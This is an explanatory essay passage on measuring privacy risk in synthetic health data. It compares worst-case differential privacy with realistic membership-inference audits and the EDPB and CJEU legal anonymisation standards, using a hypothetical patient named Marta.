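| Audit with an artificial table | chosen to stand out | chosen to expose the target | often sees internal parameters | average |
| Differential privacy with δ = 0 | everyone | every table | every attacker | every output |
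| Differential privacy with δ above 0 | everyone | every table | every attacker | rare exceptions, limited by δ |

Only differential privacy covers the extreme in every column. Much of the disagreement comes from people defending one column and attacking another.

### Reasons to protect against the worst case

The hospital owes confidentiality to each patient. If an insurer identifies Marta, it doesn't help her that the other 999 patients are safe. Ganev and De Cristofaro warn against assuming that a generator is private because it generalizes well. A generator can perform as well on new patients as on its training data, on average, and still have memorized a few people.

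The harm to those few can be severe. Ganev and De Cristofaro give the example of the United Nations' migration agency, which released differentially private synthetic data about victims and perpetrators of human trafficking. Even if a synthetic row exactly matches a real victim's record, the victim can plausibly deny that the record was in the data, because the same row could have appeared without it.

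This is a strong reason to look at the most exposed person in the hospital's real table, but no reason to consider tables the hospital doesn't have.

A second reason is that the hospital can't recall a published file, while attackers' methods and data keep improving. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU's member states. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) warn that AI agents will probably make re-identification cheaper and faster. They recommend reassessing anonymised data periodically, but the hospital can't undo the publication if a reassessment finds that the risk has become too high.

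The hospital should therefore assume an attacker stronger than any it knows of today. It is less clear that the hospital should assume one who knows all the other 999 records, because the most likely way to get them is to steal the hospital's table, which also contains Marta's record. Defenders of the assumption can reply that the hospital then doesn't need to predict what attackers will know, since a limit that holds against someone with 999 records also holds against someone with ten.

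Losses also add up across releases. In an example from the EDPB, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 in total. Anyone who reads both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, although neither report gives an individual salary.

Two releases that each reveal almost nothing may together reveal everything, so the hospital can miss a leak of this kind if it tests each release separately. For the same reason, it can't add up the scores from attacks to measure the combined risk. With differential privacy, it can add up the values of ε and stay within a fixed total.

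Adding up the ε values works only if somebody tracks every release. If Marta's insurer and her pharmacy also publish synthetic data, probably nobody will calculate her total. The total can also grow too large for the guarantee to mean much. Five releases with ε = 1 each give a total of 5, which allows an attacker an advantage of up to 0.99.

The results of a privacy test can themselves reveal information about the real records. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, leading vendors show clients exact similarity scores for each synthetic dataset. The software computes these scores from the real records, and an attack called ReconSyn uses them to reconstruct training records.

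### Where protection against membership inference stops

The most general argument for focusing on membership is that preventing membership inference also limits how much other attacks gain from a person's record. As we saw with the memorization gap, any method that guesses Marta's HIV status better because her record was in the training data also works as a membership test. If no membership test works well, her record can't improve such guesses much. At ε = 0.1, for example, it can raise their accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

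This also explains why the membership game gives the attacker Marta's complete record, even though an insurer who had it would seem to have little left to learn. To turn a guess about her HIV status into a membership test, the tester has to know whether the guess is right, so an attacker in the game who didn't know her status might miss a leak about it.

The argument requires that no membership test works, including tests that nobody has tried, so a hospital can't use it just because ten attacks have failed.

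It also protects Marta only against inferences that depend on her own record. It does not prevent inferences from population facts, such as the link between smoking and lung disease that let the insurer guess about Jonas.

Relatives are a harder case. Suppose a generator of synthetic genomes learns from both Marta and her identical twin, Clara. If the release reveals a rare variant that they share, an attacker who knows Clara is in the data can infer that Marta has it too. Removing Marta's record might hardly change this, because Clara's contains the same variant. Marta's memorization gap could then be close to zero even though the release reveals something about her that is not true of the population.

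Differential privacy still helps here. If only Clara is in the data, the limit on her record's influence also limits what anyone can learn about Marta from that record. If both are in the data, the hospital has to count them together, as it would a patient with two rows, so ε = 1 becomes ε = 2. For four siblings, ε = 4, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to 55. As the group grows, the limit becomes too weak to matter and what the members share starts to look like a fact about a population, since no sharp line separates a very large family from a small population.

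Lawyers face the same problem with real genomes. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* describes a hospital that removes names and birth dates from genome sequences and shares them with a research institute. A patient may still be identifiable through a relative's genetic data, which neither organisation holds. Chatzitheodorou points out that the EDPB's draft does not yet address this scenario.

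### The expert panel's advice

The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues is the most systematic attempt so far to agree on how to measure these risks, and some of its advice conflicts with common worst-case practice. The organisers found most candidates through the editorial board of one privacy journal and the committee of one conference, and the rest through recommendations. They invited twenty experts, of whom thirteen accepted. The organisers wanted technical expertise, so they included no patient representatives or members of ethics committees.

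The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts score statements anonymously, see how the group answered, and score them again. All thirteen experts took part in three rounds in 2024. The organisers stopped once the scores no longer changed significantly between rounds. They counted a consensus if the middle half of the scores spanned no more than one point on a five-point scale. The panel agreed with ten of the eleven statements and was uncertain about the other. These results show what a group of specialists believes, and on some points the panel also had evidence from simulations.

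#### Measuring everyone

The panel argues that the hospital has to measure everyone's risk to find the maximum, and advises against testing only records labelled "vulnerable" in advance. "Vulnerable" can refer to people whom disclosure would harm most, such as those with HIV, or to people with rare values. Neither group necessarily contains the people an attacker is most likely to succeed against, because that depends on the dataset and the attack.

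The advice is compatible with protecting the most exposed person. It is against guessing who that person is. The evidence supports it, since testing only the records with the highest vulnerability scores missed at least half of the records at noticeable risk.

But shadow-model attacks on everyone would take far too long, and the vulnerability score still picks targets much better than chance. A sensible compromise is to run faster attacks on all the patients, then use shadow models on those who look exposed under any of these or have a high vulnerability score. The hospital should also keep the individual results, because reporting only the average would lose the information that the panel wanted it to collect.

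The panel also distinguishes between testing a generator and testing a release. To judge a generator, the hospital should test several synthetic datasets (the panel's report suggests ten) and report the average and variation of the results. When it is deciding whether to publish one particular file, the result for that file may matter most.

#### When knowing more seems to make an attack weaker

Many tests give the attacker every attribute of the target and call this the worst case. Pilgram and colleagues tested this assumption on ten health datasets, each with 50,000 records and 20 attributes. They trained a generator on 10,000 records from each dataset and drew another 10,000 at random as targets. The attacker called a target a member if its values matched those of a synthetic row. They repeated the attack for every non-empty set of attributes, or 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 sets per dataset.

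The average F1 score fell as the attacker used more attributes. The highest score for each number of attributes levelled off, then dropped sharply when the attacker used all 20, because a synthetic row rarely matches a real one in every column. An attacker who requires a complete match therefore finds almost no members.

Some of the higher F1 scores with few attributes may reflect a baseline instead of a leak. About a fifth of the targets were members, so calling everyone a member gives an F1 of 0.33. An attacker who matches on a single common value calls nearly everyone a member.

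The simulation shows that exact matching on every column is a poor attack, but not that an attacker is better off knowing less. Someone who knows 20 attributes can ignore 15 of them, as the attack based on counting queries in effect does.

Pilgram and colleagues similarly recommend trying all combinations of the attributes an attacker could know and taking the highest result as the worst-case estimate. The hospital should then test the combination that produced it on fresh targets, just as it should when it picks the best of several attacks.

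Two of the thirteen experts disagreed with letting the hospital decide which attributes an attacker could know. A diagnosis is easier to find out for some people than for others. Neighbours can often see that someone is obese, but a patient with a rare kidney disease may not even recognise its name. A private attribute may also become public later. The panel's wording allows for this because it counts every attribute as known in some settings.

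#### Whether ε means anything

The panel's sharpest criticism of differential privacy is that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0. Two experts were unsure about this statement, and comments on it suggested asking for small values instead of values close to 0. Researchers don't agree on what counts as small. Pilgram and colleagues cite papers that use 0.1 or 1, call anything below 3 low, find 4 reasonable, or accept anything below 10. Values used in industry and government range from 0.1 to more than 18. The panel therefore wants hospitals to test differentially private releases with the same attacks as other releases.

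The criticism is right in practice. Two generators with ε = 4 can leak very different amounts, and the hospital can't tell from ε alone how much either of them leaks.

However, ε has a clear meaning as a limit at any value. At ε = 1, an insurer who sees a 1% chance that Marta was a patient cannot raise that estimate above 2.7% from the synthetic data. That is useful protection, although 1 is not very close to 0. At ε = 10, the limit offers almost no protection. A hospital can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the limit as a probability for a stated attacker alongside ε.

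### The gap between real attacks and the limit

Another objection is that attackers who see only the synthetic data learn far less than differential privacy allows. At ε = 10 the guarantee allows an attacker to be nearly certain of a person's membership, yet the best attack on MST described earlier had an AUC of only 0.61. Auditors got close to the limit only when they could read the generator's internal counts and choose a very small table that exposed the target. Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge that this gap supports the argument that differential privacy overestimates realistic risks.

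The successful audits use a more unusual target, a less favourable table and a better-informed attacker than the realistic attacks, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from each. If most of the gap comes from hiding the parameters, the hospital loses that protection as soon as it lets customers use the fitted generator. If most of it comes from the artificial table, the protection depends on how much the real patients resemble each other, and Marta may have little of it.

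Defenders of the guarantee can also point out that stronger attacks have often succeeded where others failed, as with MST at ε = 1. But this answers only part of the objection, because the attacker in the successful audit of MST had help that the insurer won't have.

Relying on the gap is a reasonable bet for a hospital if its dataset would do little harm if leaked. The hospital could choose ε = 10, run strong attacks, and publish if they fail. Its evidence of safety would then be almost entirely the failed attacks, as it would be for a generator with no guarantee. For a list of HIV patients or trafficking victims, that evidence seems too weak, because publication can't be undone.

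### The cost in accuracy

Protecting everyone against every attacker makes the data less accurate, particularly for small tables. In the Texas hospital tests with 1,000 records, differential privacy with ε = 10 lowered a Bayesian network's accuracy by six percentage points. The formal guarantee at that ε rules out very little, although the noise may still weaken actual attacks.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no generator can reveal the only cardiac sarcoma to researchers while hiding that patient from everyone else. The rest arises because the protection must hold for every possible table, so the noise has to be large enough to hide a patient who resembles nobody, even if the real table contains no such patient. The hospital can't look at its own table and reduce the noise accordingly, because the amount of noise would then depend on the patients and could itself reveal something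 about them.

Worst-case protection also harms some research more than others. It hardly affects research on common cancers, but may make research on Marta's disease impossible. The people who gain the most protection are therefore those whose diseases become hardest to study. Some of them might accept more risk in exchange for better data, but they can't make that choice when one guarantee covers the whole table.

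The hospital could instead let approved researchers use detailed data in a secure system and publish only a heavily protected version. This reduces the number of possible attackers rather than the information in the detailed data. It also gives up the main advantage of synthetic data, that anyone can download it.

### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data. Data are anonymous if no one could identify a person in them by means "reasonably likely" to be used.

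The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, applied this test in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their data.

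The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The same comments could be personal data for the SRB, which could look up the authors, but anonymous for Deloitte if it had no way to identify them. The SRB still had to tell the authors about Deloitte, because that duty applied when it collected the comments. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in essentially the same way as the GDPR.

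In the full judgment, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the Court explains that a means of identification does not count if the risk "appears in reality to be insignificant". The risk can be insignificant because the law prohibits that means or because using it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money or work. The Court gave no number for "insignificant". It added that if later recipients might be able to identify someone, the data are personal when they reach those recipients. If a hospital puts a file on its website, the recipients include Marta's colleague, her insurer and everyone else.

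The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* gives 30 October as the end of public consultation. The final version will replace an opinion from 2014, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft updates the three criteria introduced in that opinion, singling out, linkability and inference, and renames them No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A dataset that meets all three is anonymous, but one that fails any of them needs further analysis before the hospital can treat it as anonymous.

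The draft explicitly applies the third criterion to synthetic data. An inference counts against the hospital if it concerns one identifiable person, could affect her rights or interests, and could not have come from general knowledge or data about the population. Inferring membership can count too, as in an example where an attacker works out from supposedly anonymous data that a man named Alex belongs to a rowing club.

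To check whether an inference depends on someone's record, the EDPB's draft suggests making the release with and without that record and comparing what an attacker could infer. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, but here it is applied to only one real table. The EDPB also agrees with those who don't count population facts as leaks. For example, loan records can still be anonymous even if a bank uses patterns in them to predict that a new applicant won't repay.

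Measured against the four meanings, the legal standard is a worst-case standard for people and a realistic one for everything else:

- **Person.** The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every individual in it. The levels of protection can differ, but an attack that succeeds against one person is enough to fail. It doesn't count if the attacker has no way to tell which of many guesses is the correct one.
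- **Other records.** The hospital has to assess its actual data, and doesn't have to consider every table it might have had.
- **Attacker.** The hospital has to consider anyone who might realistically get the data, which can include colleagues, journalists, unethical companies and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated. But the hospital can ignore means that nobody is reasonably likely to use, and it can normally assume that people will obey the law unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't.
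- **Output.** The test applies to the data that recipients can get. If they can also query the generator, Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that the hospital has to assess the generator as well.

The EDPB also offers a simplified test that ignores differences between recipients. This test is closer to a worst-case standard for attackers, but it is optional, and the EDPB says it can go beyond what the law requires.

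A small ε is therefore good evidence for the hospital, and in some respects more than the law requires. A large ε is not enough, because a guarantee that allows near certainty about Marta can't show that her risk is insignificant. An average attack score isn't enough either, because it can look good while one patient remains identifiable.

The law may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), an October press release, announced the member states' position on simplifying the EU's data and privacy rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the current definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

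### What both sides accept

Supporters and critics of the worst-case approach agree that similarity scores can't show that a release is private. The panel advised against reporting them as a measure of privacy, and Ganev and De Cristofaro reach the same conclusion from the perspective of differential privacy. Yet about half of the leading vendors rely on these scores alone to demonstrate privacy to clients.

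Both sides also want differentially private releases tested with attacks, at least when ε is large. The panel wants to measure a risk that ε doesn't describe. Supporters of differential privacy want to catch faulty software and see how much protection remains when the formal guarantee is weak.

Both sides agree that a good average does not excuse a serious leak about one patient. They disagree about how much to assume the attacker knows, and whether the hospital should give up accuracy to guarantee protection for tables it will never have. Those choices depend on how much harm a leak would do and who can get the data, so a hospital could reasonably accept ε = 10 for a survey of waiting times and refuse it for a register of HIV patients.
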